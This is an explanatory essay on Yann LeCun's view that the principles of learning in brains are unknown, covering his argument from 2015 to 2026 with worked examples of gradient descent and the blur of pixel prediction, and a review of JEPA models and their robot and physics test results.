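# Yann LeCun's claim that the principles of learning in brains are unknown, and what it means for human-level AI

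## What LeCun claims, and the terms needed to follow it

Yann LeCun is a French computer scientist and one of the founders of deep learning, the neural-network technology behind today's AI. He developed convolutional neural networks, a design for recognising images, at Bell Laboratories in the late 1980s. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In November 2025, after 12 years at Meta, he told Mark Zuckerberg he was leaving, as The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026) recounts. He is now executive chairman of AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence), which he founded, and a professor at New York University.

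LeCun holds that nobody yet knows the principles by which animals and people learn, and that human-level AI will not arrive until somebody works them out, because bigger computers alone will not be enough. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with Manyika, a Google executive, LeCun says that many people in AI believe they already have the right paradigm and need only scale it up. He expects that "a few conceptual breakthroughs" will be needed first. By human-level AI he means systems with all the abilities of people. He prefers the phrase to "artificial general intelligence" because he denies that human intelligence is general, pointing out that a $30 gadget can beat most people at chess.

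### The argument as three premises and a conclusion

The argument below is a reconstruction from LeCun's lectures, papers and interviews. He does not present it in numbered steps, but it is divided here so that a reader can accept one part and reject another.

1. Animals and people learn in ways that present machines do not.
2. Nobody yet knows the principles that make this kind of learning possible.
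3. Human-level AI needs those principles in some form.
4. So the date of human-level AI depends on discoveries, and not on computing power alone.

There are two gaps between animals and machines, one in how fast they learn and one in how independently. On speed, LeCun (2024) complained in slides for a Harvard lecture that supervised learning, in which people label the examples, needs many labels, and that learning by trial and error needs "insane amounts of trials", while animals and people pick up new tasks very quickly. On independence, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, describe a toddler with a new toy, who may poke at it, copy another child, follow an adult's instructions or stop and daydream about it. The toddler switches between these without help, whereas engineers choose an AI system's data and training recipe, and after release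 the system learns "essentially nothing". That is slightly overstated, since some newer methods do adjust a model while it runs, though Dupoux and colleagues count these as minor variations on a rigid system. Either gap could close without the other, since a machine might learn from as few examples as a child does and still need engineers to pick every one.

"Unknown" can also mean two things. IET's *Biology continues to inspire AI* reports a panel at which LeCun said that people figure out the world far more efficiently than machines can, and asked, "What is the underlying principle?" A biologist could take this as a question about what happens in brains, and an engineer as a question about what procedure would give a machine the same ability. LeCun asks it mostly as an engineer. If somebody built a machine that learned as a child does, his question would have an answer, even if nobody knew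 how the child's brain worked.

LeCun tends to assert, more than argue, that human-level AI needs these principles. In a French press file that the Collège de France issued for his 2016 inaugural lecture there, he said that people discover the world without supervision, and that researchers will be unable to build intelligent systems until they get machines to do the same. His premise is that AI needs the principles "in some form", since he allows the machinery to differ, as an aeroplane's differs from a bird's. But the more loosely those words are read, the harder the premise is to test, because any machine that succeeded could then count as using the principles.

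The last item on the list is a conclusion from the other three. In *L'apprentissage Profond*, the slides of that 2016 lecture, LeCun estimated that a brain performs about 10^16 operations a second, against a few times 10^12 for the fast processors of the day. He put the shortfall at a factor of 10,000, then raised it to about a million because synapses, the connections between nerve cells, are complicated. A millionfold gain would take 30 years at the historical pace of improvement in chips, which points to 2045. He did not forecast human-level AI for that year, writing that "Compute power is not the whole story". A later slide lists the pieces AI lacks "besides computation", so he was not dismissing hardware. His conclusion also assumes that computing power does not itself produce the missing ideas. If it lets researchers, or AI systems working for them, test ideas much faster, the date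 depends indirectly on computing power.

### How a neural network learns: an example with two weights

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and passes on the sum, often after a simple operation such as replacing negative values with zero. The weights roughly correspond to the strengths of synapses in a brain. Training the network means changing its weights to reduce the loss, which is a measure of how wrong its outputs are.

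The usual method of training is gradient descent. LeCun compares it to walking in the mountains in fog: the walker cannot see the village in the valley, but can feel which way the ground slopes and takes a step downhill. His slides include about the smallest network on which one can watch it happen. One unit multiplies the input X by a weight w1, the next multiplies the result by a weight w2, and so the output is Y = w1 × w2 × X. The network should learn to return its input unchanged. With one training example, input 1 and desired output 1, the loss is the squared error:

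loss = (1 − w1 × w2)²

Start both weights at 0.5. The output is 0.25 and the loss is 0.75², or 0.5625.

For each weight, gradient descent needs the rate at which the loss changes as that weight rises. Backpropagation calculates these rates with the chain rule of calculus, starting at the output and working backwards. Raising the output Y lowers the loss at a rate of 2 × 0.75 = 1.5. The weight w2 multiplies a value of 0.5 (the input times w1), so raising w2 lowers the loss at a rate of 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The weight w1 affects the output only through w2, so raising w1 lowers the loss at a rate of 1.5 × w2 × 1 = 0.75. With a step size of 0.1, each weight rises by 0.075 to 0.575, and the loss falls to about 0.448. After ten steps in all, both weights are about 0.98 and the loss is about 0.001.

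The two changes were equal only because the weights started equal. In general, the change to w1 depends on the value of w2. If w2 had started at 1, with w1 still at 0.5, w1 would have changed twice as much as w2. If w2 had started at −0.5, w1 would have gone down instead of up. If both weights start at zero, both changes are zero, so learning never begins.

Credit assignment is the general problem of working out which of very many connections were responsible for a good or bad result. In this example, a computer solves it by looking up w2. In a brain, it is much less obvious how information about the strength of one synapse could reach another synapse earlier in the chain. This is one reason some researchers look for a different kind of learning rule in biology.

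### Ways of training, and world models

The example is supervised learning because a person supplied the desired output. Self-supervised learning needs no such labels. Engineers hide part of the input, such as the next word of a sentence or the next moment of a video, and train the network to predict it from the rest. In 2016 LeCun still called this unsupervised learning, and his slides estimated that a reward carries a few bits of information, and only for some examples, while a label carries 10 to 10,000 bits and a missing stretch of video carries millions. A network with billions of weights needs a great deal of information to set them all, and he argues that only predicting the input can provide enough.

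Reinforcement learning means learning which actions to take from the rewards that follow them. Formally, the goal is to maximise expected total reward, with later rewards usually counting for less than earlier ones. Rewards may come long after the actions that led to them. A program learning chess, for example, is rewarded only when the game ends, so the training method must estimate how much each move contributed to the result.

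A large language model (LLM) is a network that learns to predict the next piece of text. Because the number of possible pieces is finite, it can give each one a probability. Developers usually train it further with human feedback. People rate its answers, and reinforcement learning makes answers like the well-rated ones more likely. When the answer is a program or a mathematical proof, a computer can check it instead. LLMs already combine self-supervised and reinforcement learning, and both use backpropagation. Researchers who see no need for a new principle think a larger, better-engineered version of this combination would be enough for human-level AI.

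A world model predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an imagined action. A system with such a model can plan by specifying a goal state and searching for actions that lead to it. LeCun and Manyika discuss world models as what pure LLMs lack, although LeCun grants that some newer systems do a primitive kind of search by generating many answers and picking the best. The prediction need not be complete. Someone who drops a bottle knows that it will fall and perhaps splash, but not where each droplet will go. LeCun's design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), therefore predicts an abstract summary of the input instead of every detail.

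### Three meanings of "principle of learning"

People who argue over LeCun's claim often mean different things by a principle of learning. They may mean a learning rule, which specifies how each connection changes. In the two-weight network, the rule is gradient descent with backpropagation. They may mean an objective, the quantity that learning increases or decreases, which in that network is the squared error. Or they may mean an organisation of learning, meaning whatever determines what data to learn from, when to learn and which kind of learning to use. The two-weight network has no organisation of its own, because a person chose the training example and the step size and decides when to stop.

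The machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan was referring to the learning rule when he said "We don't know how neurons learn" in a 2014 interview, excerpted in *Machine Learning Maestro Michael Jordan* (2014). He then wondered whether small changes in the strength of synapses are really responsible for learning.

LeCun keeps backpropagation as the learning rule. According to a summary, his position paper *A path towards autonomous machine intelligence* (2022) asks how machines can reason and plan in ways compatible with gradient-based learning. It proposes an architecture whose modules are all differentiable, so backpropagation can train them. In 2016 he wanted "good principles for unsupervised learning", as his closing slide put it, and finding them is chiefly a matter of choosing the objective, the quantity that training minimises. The same slides show why that choice matters. When researchers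 trained a network to predict video by minimising squared error, it produced a blurry average of all the possible futures, because backpropagation had successfully minimised the wrong quantity.

LeCun's more recent work puts more emphasis on how learning is organised, though his 2016 list of missing pieces already included a single algorithm to unite supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning. Dupoux and colleagues propose a controller, System M, that would monitor signals such as prediction error and uncertainty rather than process sights or sounds itself. It would use these signals to select what to learn from, adjust the objective, and switch between watching, acting and replaying memories. Their examples come from animals and children. Infants attend most to moderately complex scenes, which gives them something like a curriculum, and during sleep the brain shuts out sensory input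 while it replays stored experience. System M is so far a blueprint, as Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge.

What counts as evidence depends on which meaning a person has in mind. If neuroscientists showed that the brain runs something close to backpropagation, that would answer much of Jordan's question but not LeCun's, because LeCun already considers that rule good enough for machines. The success of LLMs is mainly evidence about the objective. It counts somewhat against LeCun, who admits to Manyika that he was surprised such a simple form of prediction works so well for text. It is much weaker evidence about organisation, since people still arrange the training.

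### What LeCun does not claim

LeCun told Manyika there is "no question in my mind" that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, including science. He disputes how they will get there and when. Dupoux and colleagues judge that fully autonomous learning systems of broad scope are "probably decades away", but this forecast is about one ability and is not quite the same as a date for human-level AI.

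He does not want engineers to copy the brain either. In his 2016 slides, he says that copying biology blindly, without understanding the underlying principles, is "doomed to failure". In a 2015 interview quoted in *Brains, real and metaphorical*, he said that his models "do not aspire to be models of the brain" and that many of their components come from theory, intuition or trial.

LeCun also does not seem to think AI should wait for neuroscience, since he has kept proposing and building systems while the workings of the brain remain unsettled. In *Will Learning Machines Take Over the World?*, an article for young readers, LeCun (2024) writes that neural networks will improve our understanding of how brains work. Dupoux and colleagues likewise expect that attempts to build autonomous learners, including failed ones, will give biologists quantitative models of how animals learn.

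## LeCun's argument from 2015 to 2026

LeCun gave the fullest early version of his argument on 4 February 2016, in the Collège de France lecture *L'apprentissage Profond* (listed in English as *Deep learning*, 2016). He has since revised several times his account of what AI lacks, but has barely changed his view that it lacks something basic that more computing power will not supply.

### Bats, aeroplanes and the "equivalent of aerodynamics"

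LeCun began by asking whether engineers should copy the brain. In his view, the brain shows that intelligent machines are possible, much as birds and bats showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible. Clément Ader, a French engineer, modelled his Éole on the bat, and it left the ground in 1890, 13 years before the Wright brothers flew. The magazine Scienceline describes Ader's aircraft as little more than chairs with large bat wings, and reports that he flew several hundred metres with very little control. LeCun wrote on his slide that people who aren't French have probably never heard of the Éole.

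According to LeCun, Ader couldn't know which features of a bat mattered. Aerodynamics later provided a way to tell. An aeroplane uses the same basic principles of flight as a bird, but it doesn't need feathers or flapping. LeCun thinks AI researchers are roughly where Ader was. Some details of the brain must be essential to intelligence, while others are accidents of evolution or side effects of building with biochemistry, and no theory yet separates them. He therefore asks on his slide, "What is the equivalent of aerodynamics for understanding intelligence?"

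This works well as a warning against blind copying, but it is weaker as evidence that theory has to come first, and the same lecture contains a counterexample. Convolutional networks alternate between layers that detect local features and layers that pool the results, an arrangement that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had described in the visual cortex in 1962. Researchers kept that detail, dropped nearly everything else about the cortex, and by 2012 had the best image recognisers in the world. Yet LeCun listed why these networks work so well as an open question. Engineers had relied largely on experiment to find a feature that mattered. If the same happens with learning, a working method could arrive years before a theory that explains it. LeCun could probably accept that, since he mostly wants the method, but then he demands more than he needs when he says researchers must "understand the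 principles".

### The hardware arithmetic

LeCun's estimate of the brain's computing power is a single multiplication:

10^11 neurons × 10^4 synapses per neuron × 10 spikes per second = 10^16 operations per second

LeCun counted one operation each time a spike, the brief electrical pulse a nerve cell uses to signal to others, crossed a synapse. He compared the total with the processors of the day, including a $3,000 graphics card that could do 8 × 10^12 operations a second. On those figures the brain is 1,250 times as fast as the card. LeCun rounded this up to 10,000, then multiplied by 100 to account for the complexity of synapses, for a total factor of a million. That is about 20 doublings, so his estimate of 30 years, to 2045, implies that chips double in power every 18 months, a common version of Moore's law.

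The calculation compares a brain with one card, but many cards can work together. At the slide's prices, 1,250 cards would have matched the basic estimate in 2016 for less than $4 million. Closing the full gap would have taken a million cards and cost $3 billion. Ten thousand chips, each a hundred times as fast as the 2016 card, have the same total throughput as those million cards, and companies now train large models on clusters of about that size or bigger. By total throughput, the hardware arrived about two decades ahead of LeCun's schedule. The brain is still more energy-efficient. It runs on 25 watts and the 2016 card on 500, so by the basic estimate the brain did about 25,000 times as many operations per watt.

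If brain-scale hardware exists and human-level AI does not, that counts a little in LeCun's favour, since something other than hardware must be missing. It counts only a little because the estimate is rough. A spike crossing a synapse is not the same thing as a multiplication on a chip, and the factor of 100 was a guess. The estimate also covers only how fast a brain runs, not how much computation went into evolving one. Still, LeCun can no longer cite slow computers as part of the explanation, so his case now has to rest on the claim that the principles of learning are unknown.

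### Four missing pieces

Near the end of the lecture LeCun listed four things AI lacked "besides computation":

1. A theory of deep learning, including an explanation of why gradient descent finds good solutions when the loss has such a complicated shape.
2. A way to combine what networks learn about the world with reasoning, attention, planning and memory.
3. A single algorithm that would cover supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning. Boltzmann machines, an older type of network, "would be nice if they worked", he noted.
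4. Effective unsupervised learning, meaning the discovery of how the world is structured by watching it and living in it.

Progress on the items in the list has been uneven. Researchers at Google made large progress on attention and memory in 2017 with the transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun describes it as a stack of associative memory modules. Nobody has produced the theory, but developers built LLMs without it, and LeCun did not include theory in the list of missing concepts he published in 2022. Developers still train LLMs in separate stages, so nobody has found the single algorithm either, although its absence has held the field back less than one might have guessed in 2016.

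LeCun gave most weight to unsupervised learning. He called it the "dark matter" of AI and admitted that "we don't know how to do unsupervised learning (or even formulate it)". The words in brackets matter most for his argument, because a bigger computer helps only once researchers can write down the right objective for it to optimise. The blurry video predictions were his example.

In *Les Enjeux de la Recherche en Intelligence Artificielle*, a French essay for the same professorship, LeCun wrote more bluntly that there will be no truly intelligent machines until the problem of unsupervised learning is solved. He called the problem scientific and mathematical rather than technological, and said solving it might take years or decades, though nobody really knew. He compared intelligence to a chocolate cake in which unsupervised learning is the sponge, supervised learning the icing and reinforcement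 learning the cherry, and wrote that researchers could not yet make the sponge. He added that only some of his colleagues shared his opinion that machines would acquire common sense through unsupervised learning.

### Prediction works for text before it works for video

A year before the lecture, LeCun explained why most of the industry could ignore the problem, in an interview with the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* excerpted in *What can a Deep Learning system do that other machine learning systems can't do?* (2015). In the mid-2000s, he, Hinton, Bengio and Andrew Ng, another early deep-learning researcher, had set out to rely more on unsupervised learning than on labels. They had some success using it to prepare very deep networks for later training, but supervised learning with convolutional networks, which they had had for 20 years, ended up working in practice. Unsupervised techniques worked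 by 2015, LeCun said, but anyone could beat them by collecting more data and using labels. He expected this to change. The brain was much better at unsupervised learning, he said, so artificial systems must be "missing some very basic principles of biological learning".

That conclusion does not quite follow, because a brain might do better at the same kind of learning if it has more computing power, richer data or a head start from evolution. LeCun denied that evolution provides a head start, at least for basic notions such as the three dimensions of space or the continued existence of hidden objects. "You're not born with these concepts; you learn them," he said. He offered no evidence in the interview, and developmental psychologists have argued over this for decades.

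In 2021 LeCun, Hinton and Bengio repeated the complaint about labels and trials in a joint paper, as The Next Web (2021) reported. By then, networks such as Google's BERT had got around the problem with labels, at least for text, by learning to predict missing words in unlabelled text. LeCun had recommended this approach, called self-supervised learning, for years, though by his own account the field where it was succeeding did not particularly interest him.

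In the conversation with Manyika published in 2026, LeCun discusses his work on predicting video, which he began at least ten years before the breakthroughs with text. He hoped that a network trained to predict what happens next would learn that the world has three dimensions and that objects move independently. "If we can do video, we can do everything," he reasoned. Video turned out to be much harder than text. Many researchers tried to treat it like text, cutting each image into small squares, turning the squares into something like words and training a very large network to predict the next frames. LeCun told Manyika that this approach "doesn't work that well."

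So he was right about the kind of learning but wrong about where it would first succeed. The second mistake matters because he thought machines would need video to learn common sense. In the 2016 lecture, his example was a sentence saying that Gérard picks up his bag and leaves the room. A listener infers that Gérard stood up, walked to the door and opened it, that the bag is gone too, and that he probably did not dematerialise. LeCun attributed this ability to a predictive model built by observing the world. Current chatbots make the same inferences, and they learned to do so mostly from text. Either text contains more of that model than he expected, or answering questions about Gérard requires less of a model than he thought. LeCun leans towards the second explanation. He argues that LLMs can suddenly fail on very basic notions when a question differs from those they trained on, because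 developers cannot pay experts to cover an endless range of questions. This criticism applies better to systems that relied on such experts than to current models, which can also learn from answers that a computer checks. He describes that method in the same conversation.

### From one unsolved problem to an unknown number

In May 2022, six months before the release of ChatGPT, LeCun posted a summary of his position on Facebook, which *AGI vs. Human-Level AI* (Choe, 2022) reproduces with comments. LeCun wrote that scaling up is necessary but not sufficient, because "we are still missing some fundamental concepts". He said some of these might be close, such as a more general form of self-supervised learning. But he argued that nobody knows how many are needed, because researchers see only the most obvious ones, so nobody can predict when human-level AI will arrive.

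In his 2016 French essay, LeCun argued that further progress depended on solving one problem. By 2022, that problem was partly solved, and he described several obstacles to human-level AI. Machines would have to learn how the world works by observing it, as babies do, and learn how their own actions change it. They would need representations at several levels of abstraction to make long-term predictions, and a way to handle a world that is only partly predictable. They would also have to predict the effects of sequences of actions and break complex tasks into subtasks. All of this had to be compatible with gradient-based learning.

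Choe agreed with most of this but questioned the last condition, doubting that an objective and a procedure for optimising it can fully describe intelligence. Choe also pointed out that LeCun had left out evolution, which produced the only known intelligence.

LeCun's position paper, published the same year, groups the list into three questions. According to the summary in *A path towards autonomous machine intelligence*, these are how machines can learn, largely by observation, to represent the world, predict it and act in it; how they can reason and plan using gradient-based methods; and how they can learn perceptions and plans at many levels of abstraction and many time scales. The abstract, reproduced in Benzon's *Yann LeCun A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, opens with a question close to LeCun's 2015 complaint: "How could machines learn as efficiently as humans and animals?"

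In 2016, though, LeCun had said that researchers could not even formulate the central problem, and in 2022 he thought he could sketch a solution. In an interview reposted in ZDNET's *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, he compared existing AI to a ladder built to reach the moon. He said that getting there would take rockets, and that he could not give the details of how to build one but could give "the basic principles". He had proposed a candidate solution himself, built around JEPA, so by "unknown" he now meant that nobody knew whether it would work.

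### What animals are born with

A year later LeCun signed a paper that drew more heavily on biology than he usually does. Most of its 27 signatories were neuroscientists, so parts of it may not reflect his own emphasis. In *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023) argue that many leading researchers expect to need major breakthroughs before a machine can do everything a person can, or even everything a mouse can. They call for a large effort to "identify and understand the principles of biological intelligence" and to abstract them for use in computers and robots. This is consistent with LeCun's aeroplane analogy, since the aim is to use the brain's principles without copying its biological details.

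Zador and colleagues also propose an "embodied Turing test". In Alan Turing's original test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation. In the embodied version, an artificial animal has to behave just like its living counterpart, so an artificial beaver would have to build a dam. Zador and colleagues expect that matching the senses and movements of animals will be most of the work towards general AI, and that the remaining step to human intelligence will be considerably smaller. They think so partly because animals have been refining perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is very recent. But the time a skill took to evolve doesn't necessarily show how long engineers will need to build it. LLMs became good at language, mathematics and programming before any robot could match a mouse, which is the opposite order from the one the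 paper recommends.

Zador and colleagues write that animals are not blank slates at birth, because evolution has given them most of the skills they need or the ability to learn them quickly. This conflicts with what LeCun said in 2015. In their 2026 paper, Dupoux, LeCun and colleagues go further, writing that no natural organism starts from a randomly initialised network. They want to imitate evolution with a slow outer process that adjusts a system's starting state over many simulated lifetimes. This fills the gap Choe had noticed.

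LeCun's original argument is somewhat weaker if babies learn quickly partly because evolution prepared their brains. Some of the gap between babies and machines would then reflect what each starts with, and a better way of learning would not close all of it. An advocate of scaling could reply that training on vast amounts of text gives a machine its own version of this preparation. Computing power also becomes an obstacle again, because Dupoux and colleagues estimate that their outer process would need to run millions of simulated lives, each involving millions of data points. Finding LeCun's principles may therefore take a great deal of computing power, even if using them takes little.

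### 2026: engineers do the learning

Dupoux and colleagues also give the newest version of the diagnosis, writing that learning in current AI is "outsourced to human experts instead of being an intrinsic capability". With an LLM, for example, engineers decide how much of each kind of text to include, when to stop each stage of training and what to reward. If the result disappoints them, they change these choices and train it again.

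A child makes most of those decisions without help. Dupoux and colleagues conclude from this comparison that animals have three abilities AI systems lack: choosing what to learn from, switching between ways of learning, and sensing how well they are doing. The paper's controller, System M, is meant to supply all three. Dupoux and colleagues remark that research scientists, engineers and students do this work at present.

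They consider this a practical problem as well as a theoretical one. Engineers train a system on a fixed dataset and then release it into a world that keeps changing and producing rare cases. More training data helps only up to a point, because no dataset includes everything that will happen later. Developers respond by training the model further on examples closer to its intended use, which again requires human work, whereas an animal in a new place learns directly from its surroundings.

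This complaint is more precise than "missing some very basic principles", and it describes something anyone can observe in an AI company. But the paper does not discuss at length the possibility that AI systems could take over the engineers' work of choosing the data, designing the rewards and starting the next round of training. Learning would then no longer depend on human experts, although each model would still learn almost nothing between rounds. One might say that the company as a whole learned autonomously but no single model did. This arrangement would answer LeCun's concern without any new principle of learning if his concern is whether people are needed, but not if it is whether a single system can adapt on the spot, as a toddler does.

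In the conversation with Manyika, LeCun describes the path to advanced AI in much the same words he used ten years earlier. In 2016 he wrote that advancing AI was a scientific question, not a technological challenge, and that no single entity had a monopoly on good ideas. He told Manyika that it was "still a scientific question", not one of scaling up or engineering resources, and that "nobody has a monopoly on good ideas".

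### Has the claim become sharper, or has it moved?

A critic could say that LeCun has kept changing his objection, each time treating whatever machines could not yet do as essential. On this account, his objection in 2015 was that AI needed labels. When LLMs learned from unlabelled text, his objection shifted to video, planning and world models. When LLMs began to reason at length and carry out long tasks, it became that they do not manage their own learning. Since 2022 he has also said that the number of missing concepts is unknown, so no success could ever show that the last of them had been found.

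Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, questions whether LeCun's ideas are new. After the ZDNET interview, Marcus (2022), in *How New are Yann LeCun's "New" Ideas?*, set seven of LeCun's statements beside similar ones of his own, most of them from a 2018 paper that LeCun had dismissed as "mostly wrong". But LeCun had already said in the 2015 interview that deep learning lacked basic principles, three years before Marcus's paper, so the similarities don't show that he came round to his critic's view without saying so. LeCun and Marcus also disagree about the remedy. Marcus had written that other techniques must supplement deep learning, whereas LeCun wants new concepts that gradient-based learning can accommodate, and in his 2022 post he describes the need for explicit symbol manipulation as other people's view. Marcus can still fairly ask why LeCun was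 so harsh about a paper that had so much in common with his own doubts.

The best reply to the charge that LeCun retreated is that he made most of his later demands at the start. In the 2016 slides, he already called for planning, memory, a predictive model learned from observation, and one algorithm to combine the different kinds of learning. He was also working on video well before LLMs existed, so he did not turn to it because they had succeeded. In the French essay, he wrote that there would be no truly intelligent machines without unsupervised learning, but he never wrote that it would be enough. Its success with text therefore does not refute him, and in one respect it supports him, because the largest advance since 2016 came from the kind of learning he had said was most important.

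That reply does not cover everything. In 2016 LeCun expected AI systems to learn common sense about everyday events by watching the world, but they learned much of it from text. The demand that a system choose its own data and monitor its own progress is largely new. His 2022 list has also become ambiguous in a way he may not have foreseen, because it can be read as a list of abilities or of mechanisms. LLM-based agents now divide long tasks into subtasks and revise their plans, at least in programming and mathematics. If the list describes abilities, that is progress on hierarchical planning. LeCun can answer that these agents should search through abstract representations of the world instead of text, but then he is requiring a particular mechanism, and he would have to show that the ability cannot go much further without it.

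Overall, LeCun's claim became more precise about learning from the physical world, and his position on language changed. The claim also became easier to test in at least one respect. Dupoux and colleagues suggest comparing people and machines by how many attempts they need to learn a new video game and how many hours of exposure they need to learn a language as well as a child does. A system built with known methods that matched people on both measures would answer most of LeCun's original complaint.

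## The learning principles LeCun proposes, and how well they work so far

LeCun has offered two candidates for the missing principles of learning. JEPA is a new objective that changes what a network learns to predict. The A-B-M design, from his 2026 paper with Dupoux and Malik, is a new way to organise learning. Both keep backpropagation as the learning rule. Nobody has built A-B-M, but researchers have built and tested many versions of JEPA, and their results give some indication of whether LeCun has correctly identified what is missing.

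### Why predicting pixels gives a blur

Imagine a video in which a white ball rolls towards a post and is equally likely to bounce left or right. A certain pixel on the left will be white (1) if the ball goes that way and black (0) if it doesn't. A network that predicts the frame has to give that pixel a single value, p. If it trains on squared error, its average loss for the pixel is

average loss = ½ × (1 − p)² + ½ × (0 − p)²

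Predicting either white or black gives an average squared error of 0.5, while predicting mid-grey, p = 0.5, gives the minimum, 0.25. The same holds on the right, so the trained network predicts a grey ball in both places, although only one white ball will appear. A bigger computer would only reach this prediction sooner. In general, the guess with the lowest average squared error is the mean of all the possible outcomes, and that mean gets blurrier as the number of possible outcomes grows.

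LLMs avoid this because they give a probability to every possible next piece of text, which nobody can do for every possible video frame. Newer video generators avoid it by diffusion, which starts from random noise and refines it into one possible future instead of averaging them all. The blur is therefore an argument against using squared error on pixels, not against generating video. LeCun also objects more broadly that most detail isn't worth predicting. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), a paper LeCun co-wrote at Meta, gives the example of the exact position of each blade of grass in a field.

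### How JEPA works, and how it can collapse

JEPA training repeats these steps over a large collection of images or videos:

1. Hide part of a video, or cut it off at some moment.
2. An encoder network turns the visible part into a list of numbers, its summary.
3. The encoder, or a copy of it, turns the hidden or future part into a summary too.
4. A predictor network takes the first summary and guesses the second. If the model is meant for controlling a robot, the predictor also receives the robot's action.
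5. The loss measures how far the guess is from the real summary.

For a model that predicts what follows an action, the loss can be written

loss = ‖ predictor(encoder(x), a) − encoder(y) ‖²

where x is what the camera shows now, a is the action, y is what the camera shows next, and the bars mean adding up the squared differences between the two lists of numbers. (V-JEPA 2 adds up absolute differences instead.) Training adjusts the encoder along with the predictor, so the loss falls whenever the encoder drops something the predictor cannot guess, such as the fluttering of leaves.

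Unfortunately, the loss also falls if the encoder drops everything. Suppose the world is a single number that goes from 1 to 3. The encoder multiplies its input by a weight w, and the predictor multiplies the summary by a weight v. The loss is then

loss = (v × w × 1 − w × 3)² = w² × (v − 3)²

The predictor should learn v = 3, the rule for how this world changes. But w = 0 also brings the loss to zero, whatever v is. In this case, which researchers call collapse, the encoder gives the same summary for every input, so the predictor is always right without learning anything.

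Much of the work on JEPA since 2022 has gone into preventing collapse. In V-JEPA 2, the real summary comes from a copy of the encoder whose weights are a running average of the encoder's past weights, and backpropagation does not pass through the copy. This makes it harder for the encoder to reduce the loss by moving the real summary towards the guess. The procedure works, but *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), also co-written by LeCun, says that theorists have only a limited understanding of why, and that it does not in general minimise any well-defined loss. That makes it an unsatisfying basis for a principle of learning. Other groups avoid the problem by freezing an encoder that has already been trained, which limits the model to the information that encoder captures.

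Randall Balestriero and LeCun proposed a cleaner way to prevent collapse in *LeJEPA* (2025). They add a second term to the loss, SIGReg, which is small only when the summaries of different inputs spread out into a round, bell-shaped cloud. Checking the shape of a cloud in hundreds of dimensions is difficult, so SIGReg projects it onto many random lines (1,024 in LeWorldModel) and checks whether the points on each line follow a bell curve. A theorem from 1936 shows that the whole cloud has the right shape if its projections onto all possible lines do. A collapsed encoder puts every point in the same place, which makes SIGReg large.

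Balestriero and LeCun tested LeJEPA on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by training a simple classifier on the summaries. It named the object correctly 77.1% of the time with a network of 0.3 billion weights and 78.5% with one of 0.6 billion. When they used the summaries for new image tasks, LeJEPA consistently beat I-JEPA, an earlier version for images, with a smaller network and less training. Training also stayed smooth at 1.8 billion weights. LeCun seems to have found something like a principle here, because a short formula backed by a theorem replaced a collection of tricks.

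However, the usual predictor makes only one guess. If an outcome is both unpredictable and important, such as whether the car ahead will turn left or right, either the encoder leaves it out or the predictor averages the summaries of the two outcomes, which brings back the blur in a more abstract form. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, describes a variant that can represent several possible futures, but the variant's designers have so far supported it only with theory and toy experiments.

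### Planning by searching through actions

A trained JEPA can plan if someone gives it a picture of the goal. The encoder summarises the present view and the goal picture. A search program then draws a few hundred random sequences of actions, and the predictor runs each one forward, feeding its own guesses back in as it goes. The program scores each sequence of H actions by how close it ends to the goal:

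cost = ‖ predicted summary after H actions − summary of the goal ‖²

The program keeps the best-scoring sequences, generates similar ones, and repeats this several times. The robot carries out the first action of the best plan, takes another picture and plans again. The program needs no reward or demonstration of the task. Its weights don't change during this process, so it isn't learning.

### V-JEPA 2 on real robots

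Assran and colleagues trained the V-JEPA 2 encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze it and trained a predictor on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm, with the arm's movements recorded but no labels for the task or for success. They tested the model on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. For comparison, they used Octo, a model already trained on over a million robot recordings, which they trained further to imitate the same kind of robot video. Each figure below averages ten trials in each laboratory.

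| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

There were few trials, and V-JEPA 2 oddly succeeded more often at placing a box than at grasping one, even though placing it involves grasping it first. The scores must therefore depend a good deal on how the experimenters set up each trial. Still, V-JEPA 2 did better than the systems it was compared with on everything except simple reaching, after very little robot experience. This gives some support to LeCun's idea that a machine can learn most of what it needs by watching and only a little by acting.

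The experimenters gave more help than the table shows. For the pick-and-place tasks they supplied three pictures, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place, and so broke the task into steps themselves. They also tried different camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. Longer plans remain difficult because prediction errors add up and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. In 2022 LeCun listed working out the steps of a complex task among the abilities AI was missing, and V-JEPA 2 also lacks it.

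Scaling helped too. Training on eleven times as many videos raised the average score on six recognition tests by 1.0 point, a network about three times the size added 1.5, and longer training added 0.8. Longer, sharper video brought the total gain to 4.0 points, for an average score of 88.2%. These results fit LeCun's view that scaling is necessary but not sufficient, but they do not show that a JEPA keeps improving with scale for longer than other models do.

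### Do these models understand physics?

Developmental psychologists test babies by showing them impossible events, such as an object that vanishes behind a screen, and timing how long they look. Researchers can test a network in a similar way by checking whether its prediction error rises when something impossible happens. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025), which LeCun also co-wrote, applies this test to the original V-JEPA, using pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible. The model picked out the impossible video 98% of the time on the IntPhys benchmark but only 62% of the time on InfLevel, where guessing would score 50%. Even a version trained on a single week of video did significantly better than chance.

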